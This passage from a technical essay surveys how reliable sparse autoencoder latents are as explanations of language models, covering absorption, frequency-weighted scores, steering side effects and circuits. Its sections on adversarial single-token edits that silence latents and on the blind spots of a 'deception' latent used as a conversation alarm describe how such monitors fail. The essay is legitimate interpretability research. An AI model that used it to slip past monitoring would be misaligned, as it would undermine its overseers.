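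Kim and colleagues also show that latents with no coherent pattern can score well. They took a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, had three language models label every latent, and asked three interpretability researchers to judge the results. Each gave final verdicts on about 90 to 110 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of the latents were well explained, while 43% to 46% fired on passages with no coherent pattern. In a reference set, simple score thresholds classified 58% of the patternless latents as well explained.

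The overall percentages are uncertain. Among the latents the researchers judged by hand, only about a fifth showed no pattern, and the classifier's labels matched the reference set much less closely than the researchers' did. The hand-judged latents were also not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower. Even so, the results fall well short of a dictionary in which nearly every latent has a clear meaning.

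### Weighting latents by how often they fire

The choice of latents matters as much as the choice of passages. In the post announcing the Google DeepMind team's change of priorities, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The latents that fired didn't seem to have crisp explanations. A dictionary can give this impression despite a high average score, because the usual average counts a latent that fires constantly and one that fires once in a million tokens equally.

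If latent i has score sᵢ and fires on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, the two possible averages over M latents are

plain average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

weighted average = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_M s_M) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

The denominator of the second, weighted average is L0. This average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on ordinary text, which is much closer to what someone reading a sentence on Neuronpedia would see.

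Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contrived dictionary. Most of its latents each detect one specific pair of words, and the few others are unreadable but reconstruct the whole activation. In Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, a dictionary of 131,072 latents could have 3,584 unreadable ones and 127,488 word-pair detectors. If the detectors score 1 and the others 0, the plain average is 0.97. If all the unreadable latents and one detector fire on each token, the weighted average is 1/3,585, or about 0.0003.

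Nobody would be fooled by this dictionary, because its L0 is in the thousands, but a milder version is realistic. Suppose 80 latents out of 131,072 each fire on 10% of tokens. Together they contribute an average of eight active latents per token, which is a fifth of the total if L0 is 40, but the plain average gives them a combined weight of 0.06%.

In real dictionaries, plain averages showed no clear pattern across Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, but weighted averages showed that nearly all of them became less interpretable as L0 rose. In the JumpReLU dictionaries that the team examined more closely, latents that fired more often tended to have lower scores.

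Smith and colleagues then added a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's firing rate. It removed most of the very frequent latents and tended to improve the weighted score, though reconstruction got slightly worse. They were unsure whether this was progress, since the penalty might only have split each unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. Some frequent latents might also represent something real that nobody has understood yet. The weighted average is still the better summary of what a reader will encounter, and they recommend reporting it alongside the unweighted one.

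### Whether the model uses the pattern

Smith and colleagues, despite their doubts, accept that latents show far more structure than chance would produce. The Arabic and code-error latents are strong evidence of this. But that structure can come from the text as well as from the model. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also get high automated scores. And, as with linear probes, finding structure doesn't show that later layers use it.

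*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses tests on buggy programs to show that the code-error latent fires in response to errors. These tests would have given the same results if the latent had no effect on the rest of Claude. To find out whether the model uses the latent, the researchers had to change its value and watch what the model wrote.

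## When a latent fires in unexpected contexts or stays silent when it should fire

The effect of changing a latent is hard to interpret unless you know when the latent fires. A label such as "DNA sequences" is a prediction about this, and it can fail in two ways: the latent may fire on text that isn't DNA, or stay silent on text that is. A latent's precision is the share of its firings that fit the label. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of fitting cases on which it fires. (Gao and colleagues scored labels rather than latents, which swaps the terms: a label's recall is the latent's precision.)

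A latent can have very low precision even when every displayed example fits its label. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 10,000, and a latent fires on all of those tokens but also on 1% of the others. In a million tokens, it fires correctly 100 times and wrongly 9,999 times, so its precision is about 1%. If it fires more strongly on the concept than on anything else, its 100 strongest examples will still all fit the label. To reach 90% precision, it could fire on only about 1 in 90,000 of the other tokens.

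### Weak activations

Labels often come mainly from a latent's strongest activations, and the weak ones can look quite different. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent is a mild case. Arabic script accounted for 98% of its strong firings but only 25% of its weakest. Smith and colleagues include small activations that don't seem interpretable among the main flaws of current sparse autoencoders. A user can ignore activations below a threshold, but this also discards correct weak firings.

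*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a way to find how weakly a latent can fire before its meaning becomes unclear. The method sorts the latent's activations into tenths by strength, takes four passages from one tenth, and adds an intruder, a passage on which the latent doesn't fire. A language model then tries to pick out the intruder, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing. If the model succeeds on the strongest tenth but not on the weaker ones, a label based on top examples covers only part of what the latent does.

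### A different dataset

A label can also be wrong because the examples behind it came from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only one of these datasets would have been confident in the wrong label.

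Other neurons were also misleading. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across the four datasets tested, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions were just as misleading, with patterns in 27 of 33 cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten sentences in a new dataset are a different group of neighbours.

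They didn't test sparse autoencoders, and a latent that is inactive on most text may be less prone to this than a neuron that always has some value. But labels for latents also tend to come from a single body of text. Smith and colleagues compared dictionaries for a chat model and found that the automated interpretability scores depended so much on the dataset that they were hard to interpret.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

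Some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and few named concepts are that common. Most of these latents look uninterpretable. The pattern also appears outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structures and reports that almost no latent in a high-frequency band had a clear meaning.

One view is that these latents are defects of training. If latent i fires on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, the usual JumpReLU penalty is proportional to the sum of all the pᵢ. One latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore costs the same as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent helps reconstruction even slightly more, training will prefer it. The penalty that Smith and colleagues used against frequent latents has this form:

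penalty = λ × the sum over all latents of (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

The squared term exceeds the linear term when a latent's firing rate is above p₀. With p₀ = 0.1, the latent that fires on half of all tokens now has a penalty of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 (before multiplying by λ), while the 50 rarer latents have a combined penalty of only 0.55. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty hardly affected the distribution of firing rates among the less frequent latents.

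Frequent latents may instead carry real signal that nobody has learned to read. One commenter on the team's post suggested that several of them might together describe a property that is often active and needs more than one direction. Splitting them into rarer latents could then raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to what the model represents. The team agreed that something like this was plausible. Even with the new penalty, some frequent latents remained and were interpretable, so a high firing rate alone doesn't prove a defect.

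### Overlapping directions and effects on the output

Overlap between directions can make a latent fire on the wrong feature, and this matters most when that feature is strong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured an example in *A is for Absorption*, while studying how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word. They gave the model worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and trained linear probes to read the letter from the activation at that word. For each letter, they searched Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

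One latent at layer 3, from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds about as much to the probe's reading as the main latent does on other words.

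Here the overlap gives the right answer, because "short" does start with S. If the two features were unrelated, the same arithmetic would produce a false alarm. A feature with strength 10 and a cosine of 0.12 adds 1.2 to the other reading, which could easily exceed a latent's threshold. Dictionaries with a high L0 are more prone to such errors because they let through more weak readings. Chanin and colleagues found that their first-letter latents had high sensitivity and low precision, although overlap may not be the only reason. In a dictionary with too few latents, one latent may also blend features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging.

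A label can also leave out a latent's effect on the output, as with the "short" latent. The label "the word short" describes the text that makes it fire but doesn't mention spelling. Chanin and colleagues set the latent to zero and measured the model's raw score for S minus its average score for the other letters. This difference fell by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

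Lamsiyah and colleagues separate descriptions of what makes a latent fire from descriptions of what it contributes to the output. A latent that mainly makes a particular word more likely to come next may fire in passages that have little else in common. A reader looking for a shared topic would call its behavior random.

### Why a general latent skips some cases

The "starts with S" latent stays silent on "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter and a linear probe can detect the S in the same activation. The latent for "short" now includes the S direction instead. This is called absorption, and training rewards it whenever one feature always occurs with another.

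In this example, the parent is the general feature, "starts with S", and the child is the specific one, "short". The child never occurs without the parent. Suppose their directions p and c are perpendicular and have length one, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then p when only the parent is present and p + c when both are.

A dictionary with separate latents for p and c reconstructs both cases exactly. Both latents fire at 1 on p + c, so the L1 penalty is 2. The alternative dictionary replaces the child's direction with (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. This merged latent reconstructs p + c by itself when it fires at √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

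| Dictionary | Features present | Parent latent | Child or merged latent | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Parent only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate | Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Merged | Parent only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged | Both | 0 | √2 | √2 |

The saving requires the parent latent to turn off when the child is present, which an ordinary encoder can do. If the parent latent's encoder row is p − c, its reading is 1 when only the parent is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are. The merged latent can use the row √2·c, which gives a reading of 0 in the first case and √2 in the second. The reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the error term does not favor the separate latents.

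Training can also get there gradually. If a share δ of the parent's direction has moved into the child latent, the cost on p + c is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This cost falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so there is no barrier to gradient descent. Chanin and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but the merged cost in their proof is 1 instead of √2 because they don't fix the length of decoder directions.

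Changing the sparsity rule doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. With absorption, one latent fires where two otherwise would, which lowers a penalty on the number of firings and, in a TopK autoencoder, frees a slot for another latent. In tests on artificial data, Chanin and colleagues saw absorption with both an L1 penalty and BatchTopK. The L1 test had four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, while the latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct.

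The parent latent doesn't always go silent. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent usually fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with the child, but went silent if the parent was weaker than usual. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. A user who ignores weak activations would also miss some of these cases.

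### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones and those they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the linear probes at identifying first letters.

They did not count every missed case as absorption. A larger dictionary may split "starts with L" into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, which causes no trouble if you use both. They therefore collected all the latents that clearly improved detection of a letter, then looked for words on which all of them were silent but the probe was right. They counted a case only if some other latent had a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's and removing it hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of such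 cases divided by the number of words the probe identified correctly.

This rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the letter. It rose with dictionary size and was higher at low L0, where first-letter latents also tended to have high precision and low sensitivity. A researcher who makes a dictionary larger and sparser to get cleaner top examples may therefore end up with latents that miss more cases.

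The original test works only up to about layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has already moved information about the letter to the position where it answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, without removing latents from the running model.

Kim and colleagues found a similar gap by reading examples. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own latent. Each label looked accurate on its own, and the gap became obvious only when an expert compared the two latents. The three experts found few such pairs, covering between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 latents. But by default they saw only pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.40, which would probably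 exclude most cases like "short", where the specific latent contains only a small part of the general direction.

Matryoshka training, which leaves the specific latents out of some reconstructions, cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 in the experiment by Bussmann and colleagues. Absorption can still occur when parent and child latents fall in the same block of the dictionary, because every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, so training still favors merging them.

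### Measuring missed cases

We always know when a first-letter latent should fire, but for most latents we don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, addressed this by generating new text. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten that make it fire. The procedure doesn't use a label for the latent, so a badly written label can't cause a low score.

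They applied it to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on the usual automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new, similar passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the generated passages were simply poor imitations, human annotators compared generated and real activating passages with a latent's known examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the known examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. The latents therefore seem to be responsible for most of the failures.

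Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell with size in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka. This suggests that either Matryoshka training leaves much absorption in place or, more likely, latents also miss cases for other reasons.

These averages come from a favourable selection of latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, as well as many that stopped firing when a passage was shortened. Together, these rules removed 51% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. An average can also hide a consistent failure. A latent for words that start with S could always skip "short" and still score close to 1, because few new passages written to resemble its examples would use that word.

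Latents can also stop firing when a prompt becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a weak tendency for these latents to have the lowest interpretability scores. According to the paper, they aren't necessarily less relevant to the model. Their labels may just describe them less well.

### Deliberate changes to the input

All these errors arise on ordinary text, but someone who wants to fool a latent can do much more. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes to a prompt that switch chosen latents on or off. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, they switched more than 60% of the chosen latents, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. They also silenced several latents with clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia.

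The model's activations still seemed to contain information about what the prompts were about. Li and colleagues had trained linear probes on these activations to detect properties such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the changes, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models. So the latents can change while the broader information remains. This doesn't show that probes are robust, because the changes targeted the latents. A fair comparison would search just as hard for changes that make the probes fail.

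Harmless edits disrupted the latents less. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, about 30% of the most active latents dropped out of the top group, but none of the individual latents they were tracking switched off. They tracked only the strongest latents on each prompt, so the result provides little evidence about latents that fire weakly.

### Using one latent as an alarm

Suppose a company wants to flag conversations in which a "deception" latent fires. If the latent does not fire, that is poor evidence that a conversation is safe. A more specific latent may represent the deception instead, as happened with the first letter of "short". The company should therefore test the latent on many kinds of deception and report a separate result for each, since the overall average can be high even when the latent misses one kind entirely.

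False alarms add up over a conversation. Take a latent with 90% precision per token, for a concept that occurs on 1 token in 10,000. Suppose there are 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and all the tokens with the concept are in one of them. If the false firings are scattered at random, about 110 harmless conversations will contain at least one, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations will be real cases. Requiring two firings would cut the number of harmless conversations flagged to about 0.6. In practice, false firings probably cluster, because a misleading topic can set off the latent repeatedly, so a company using the latent to flag conversations would need to measure the rate on its own data.

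Adding the more specific latents to the alarm would recover some missed cases, but nobody knows in advance how many latents are needed. Chanin and colleagues warn that the number could be much larger than expected. A company with enough labelled conversations to choose the latents and set their thresholds could use the same data to train a linear probe. When Google DeepMind's team tried to detect harmful requests, a linear probe did much better than any single latent.

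## Evidence from changing latents and watching the output

If a latent stands for something the model uses, raising or lowering its value while the model runs should change the output in a way that matches its label. It should also change little else. A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will disrupt the output somehow, so disruption alone doesn't support the label.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to measured side effects

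The best-known edit used the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when this latent was held at ten times the highest value it had reached on the training text, the model identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

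A random direction would be very unlikely to do this, so the latent's direction has something to do with the bridge. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's firings have nothing to do with the bridge, and that the label fits only the strong ones. The edit pushed the latent far beyond even its strong firings. A handful of replies also can't show how much else the edit changed, so they don't establish Anthropic's claim that it was "a precise, surgical change".

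Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured side effects directly. The researchers picked 29 latents with labels about social bias or political views, again in Claude 3 Sonnet. They added each latent's direction to the residual stream at nine strengths between −20 and 20. At each strength, they gave the model two tests of general and medical knowledge, a test of nine kinds of social bias, and a set of opinion questions about abortion and immigration.

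Steering values between −5 and 5 had little effect on the knowledge scores. Outside that range, the scores dropped sharply and the model sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 latents.

Many latents had the expected effect when set between −5 and 5. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" latent from one end of that range to the other raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration latent raised it by only 3.9. A "gender bias awareness" latent increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, so turning it up to make the model fairer would have made it more biased.

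These side effects don't prove that the latents are wrong. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in text, so a model could represent them accurately and still connect them. But the results show that a label based on what makes a latent fire is a poor guide to the effect of turning it up. One better result came from a "multiple perspectives and balance" latent, which at strength 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

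In this study, steering affected the user's question as well as the model's answer, so it may have changed how the model read the question. In a preliminary comparison, rewording the prompt was about as effective and as specific as steering. Steering also had side effects in another model, Phi-3 Mini. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered it toward refusal, and it refused more harmless requests and did worse on general benchmarks.

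### Keeping the reconstruction error

Anthropic's study added a direction to the existing activation. Another way to edit a latent is to encode the activation, change the latent's value, decode, and replace the original activation with the result. This replacement also deletes everything the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which is a serious flaw.

Write h for the activation, z for the latent values, z' for the values after the edit, D for the decoder's directions and b for its offset. The reconstruction error is e = h − (b + Dz). The flawed edit replaces h with b + Dz'. The better one adds the error back:

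h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' − z)

If no latent changes, z' equals z and the activation stays exactly as it was.

The earlier encoding example shows how much this matters. There, h was (2, 0.4), one latent fired at 1.5 along the direction (1, 0), and the reconstruction was (1.5, 0), so the error was (0.5, 0.4). Suppose the later layers compute a score of h₁ + 5h₂, and we want to know how much the latent contributes to it.

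| Edit | Activation | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.4) | 4 | 0 |
| Use the reconstruction, change no latent | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Use the reconstruction, set the latent to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| Keep the error, set the latent to zero | (0.5, 0.4) | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The flawed edit makes the latent look responsible for a drop of 4, but the reconstruction alone causes 2.5 of that. In a real model, the damage from reconstruction can be large, as it was when Gao and colleagues put their reconstruction into GPT-4.

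Setting a latent to zero while keeping the error may not remove the whole concept. In the example, the activation extends 2 along the latent's direction but the latent accounts for only 1.5, so 0.5 remains after the edit. Real errors do contain useful information: Smith and colleagues found that linear probes for harmful requests did worse on new kinds of prompts when they used only the reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an edit that keeps the error can also produce an activation that the model would never produce by itself. They recommend comparing each edit with others of the same size and using replacement values that occur naturally.

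Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models, using edits that preserve the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They found 55 latents whose activity predicted mistakes, after excluding those that mostly tracked the question's format, and compared them with randomly chosen active latents. Editing the chosen latents at the tokens of the question or answer options changed the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and the strongest wrong answer by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random ones. At the last token of the prompt, the random latents had the larger effect.

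In 41,280 edits to questions and options, the chosen latents turned only 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effect also wasn't stable when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt. These latents predict mistakes, but there is little evidence that they cause the mistakes. The random latents were not exactly matched for the size of the edit, so the modest difference in favour of the chosen latents should be treated with some caution.

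### Sparse feature circuits

Most behaviour probably depends on many latents across several layers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find the latents that matter for a given task and the connections between them. They call the result a circuit.

One of their tasks was making a verb agree with its subject. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a latent's effect, you run the model on the first prompt, give the latent the value it has on the second, and record how much m changes. Doing this separately for every latent would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from slopes:

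estimated effect = (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (new value − old value)

If the slope is 0.3 and the latent goes from 0 to 2, the estimate is 0.6. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all latents. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between the old and new values. They also treated each reconstruction error as a component, so a circuit can include errors as well as latents.

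To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues held everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In Pythia-70M, a sparse autoencoder circuit with fewer than 100 components preserved most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The 2025 version of their paper added Gemma 2 2B, where the figures were about 500 components and 50,000 neurons.

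These comparisons favor the latents, because an error component is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. When the researchers left out the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped sharply. The circuit they read and labelled for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like...") had 86 components and accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. This partial circuit made sense. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others where the clause ended, and others promoted the matching verb form.

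### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also fixed a classifier with circuits, using a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender instead of profession. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each job.

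The circuit behind the classifier's decisions contained 67 latents. The researchers read examples for each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They used no gender labels and no biographies that went against the link between gender and profession. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of the classifier's answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

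They couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none were readable enough to judge. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%. This is a practical advantage of readable latents that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the examples.

However, the task was very easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later blog post, reports that 10 of the 55 latents belong to the embedding, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. Removing just those 10 gave 85.6%. The post also tests deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training the classifier, which requires no sparse autoencoder.

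| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the biased set with gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 91.9% |

(The worst group is whichever of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses has the lowest accuracy.)

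The comparison isn't quite even, because deleting words gave 93.7% with a classifier on layer 1 but only 86.5% on layer 4, the layer SHIFT used. Still, trying another layer takes much less work than training a set of sparse autoencoders. One commenter on the post accepted the criticism and also worried that SHIFT may work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter pointed out that deletion requires you to know about the problem in advance, whereas reading a circuit could reveal one that nobody had noticed. The experiment can't show how useful that is, since everyone involved knew about the gender problem from the start.

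### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Circuits built from sparse autoencoders are hard to trace through MLPs. An earlier latent affects a later one through thousands of neurons, and how much each neuron passes on depends on the input. A connection measured on one prompt may therefore differ on another.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP instead of rebuilding an activation. It takes the MLP's input, turns on a few latents, and uses them to predict the MLP's output:

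loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show why this helps. At a single token, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is now a product of two numbers:

contribution = (earlier latent's value) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

The second number is the same for every input. If it is 0.4 and the earlier latent fires at 3, the contribution is 1.2. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents, so using a transcoder didn't make latents harder to interpret.

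*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the largest such transcoder gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts by using only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

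To explain the output on a particular prompt, they added the errors back and fixed the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. They then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are active latents, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and its links are contributions like the 1.2 above. The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning it typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

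In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have separate paths to latents that promote each word's first letter, and those latents lead to others that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model's attention goes, which the method doesn't explain.

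Adding the errors back makes the graph reproduce the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore pushed the original model's activations along a latent's direction and checked whether later latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched its predictions, with some deviations. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

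### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Checks on later latents are important because an edit can have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through h₃.

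Running the network on 1 and on 3 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't involve h₃. If we change only the first activation's component along v to match the second's, we get (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The edit made the network behave as if its input were 3, though h₃ is still 1. It took the difference between the inputs from h₁, which the network ignores, and put it into h₂, which the network doesn't normally use. The same edit along h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

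Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and breaks off as John is handing milk to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". They searched the MLP at layer 8 for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name, using pairs of prompts with the two names in opposite orders. Copying the activation along that direction from one prompt to the other cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, yet copying the entire MLP activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, the effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%, although that part had no effect by itself. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

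Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases in real models are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network gives them some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its three hidden numbers makes v the direction that carries the signal and leaves the other two unused. But in GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP with other parts of the model, so it is harder to dismiss the result as a product of the chosen coordinates.

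Latents are less exposed to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect on the output, because sparse autoencoders are trained without using that effect. The risk returns if a researcher tries many latents and keeps the ones that steer well. It is also higher for dictionaries trained on an MLP's hidden layer than for those trained on the residual stream, because the hidden layer is usually much wider than the MLP's output and so has many directions that don't affect later layers.

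### Why a failed edit proves little

Conversely, a latent can matter even when removing it doesn't change the output. Suppose two latents each add 1 to a score, and the model answers "Mary" whenever the score is above 0.5. Removing either one leaves a score of 1 and the same answer, though the model uses both. The answer changes only when both are removed. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that some parts of a model do little until a researcher removes another part, and then perform its function. Testing groups of latents can catch some of these cases, but nobody can test every group in a dictionary of millions.

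A successful edit shows that a direction can change the output in a certain way, at a certain strength, on the prompts tested. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model and has measured the side effects. Showing that the unedited model uses the latent takes more evidence. Chanin and colleagues came closer to this with their latent for "short", because they removed its normal activation and traced the effect on the model's first-letter answer to the S component of the latent's direction. Few latents have been tested this specifically, and such tests are hard to design for concepts less clear-cut than a word's first letter.

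## Theory and tests on data with known features

Changing a latent can show what its direction does to the output, but not whether the dictionary contains the language model's features, because nobody has a list of those features to check against. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the features. They pick a set of directions and make each example by adding up a random subset of them at random strengths. They then train an autoencoder on only these sums and check how many of the original directions it recovered.

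A feature usually counts as recovered if some latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity with it above a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. These thresholds are well above chance, since the best match for a given feature among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Even perfect training can't find the features if several different dictionaries explain the data equally well. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, as Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, explain. The order of the features is arbitrary, and so is the length of each direction, since doubling it and halving the strengths changes nothing. A feature can also split into several narrower ones. Apart from this, they prove that the data have essentially one solution under the following conditions:

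- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features, none with a negative strength.
- Each feature is reasonably strong, on average, when it is present.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.
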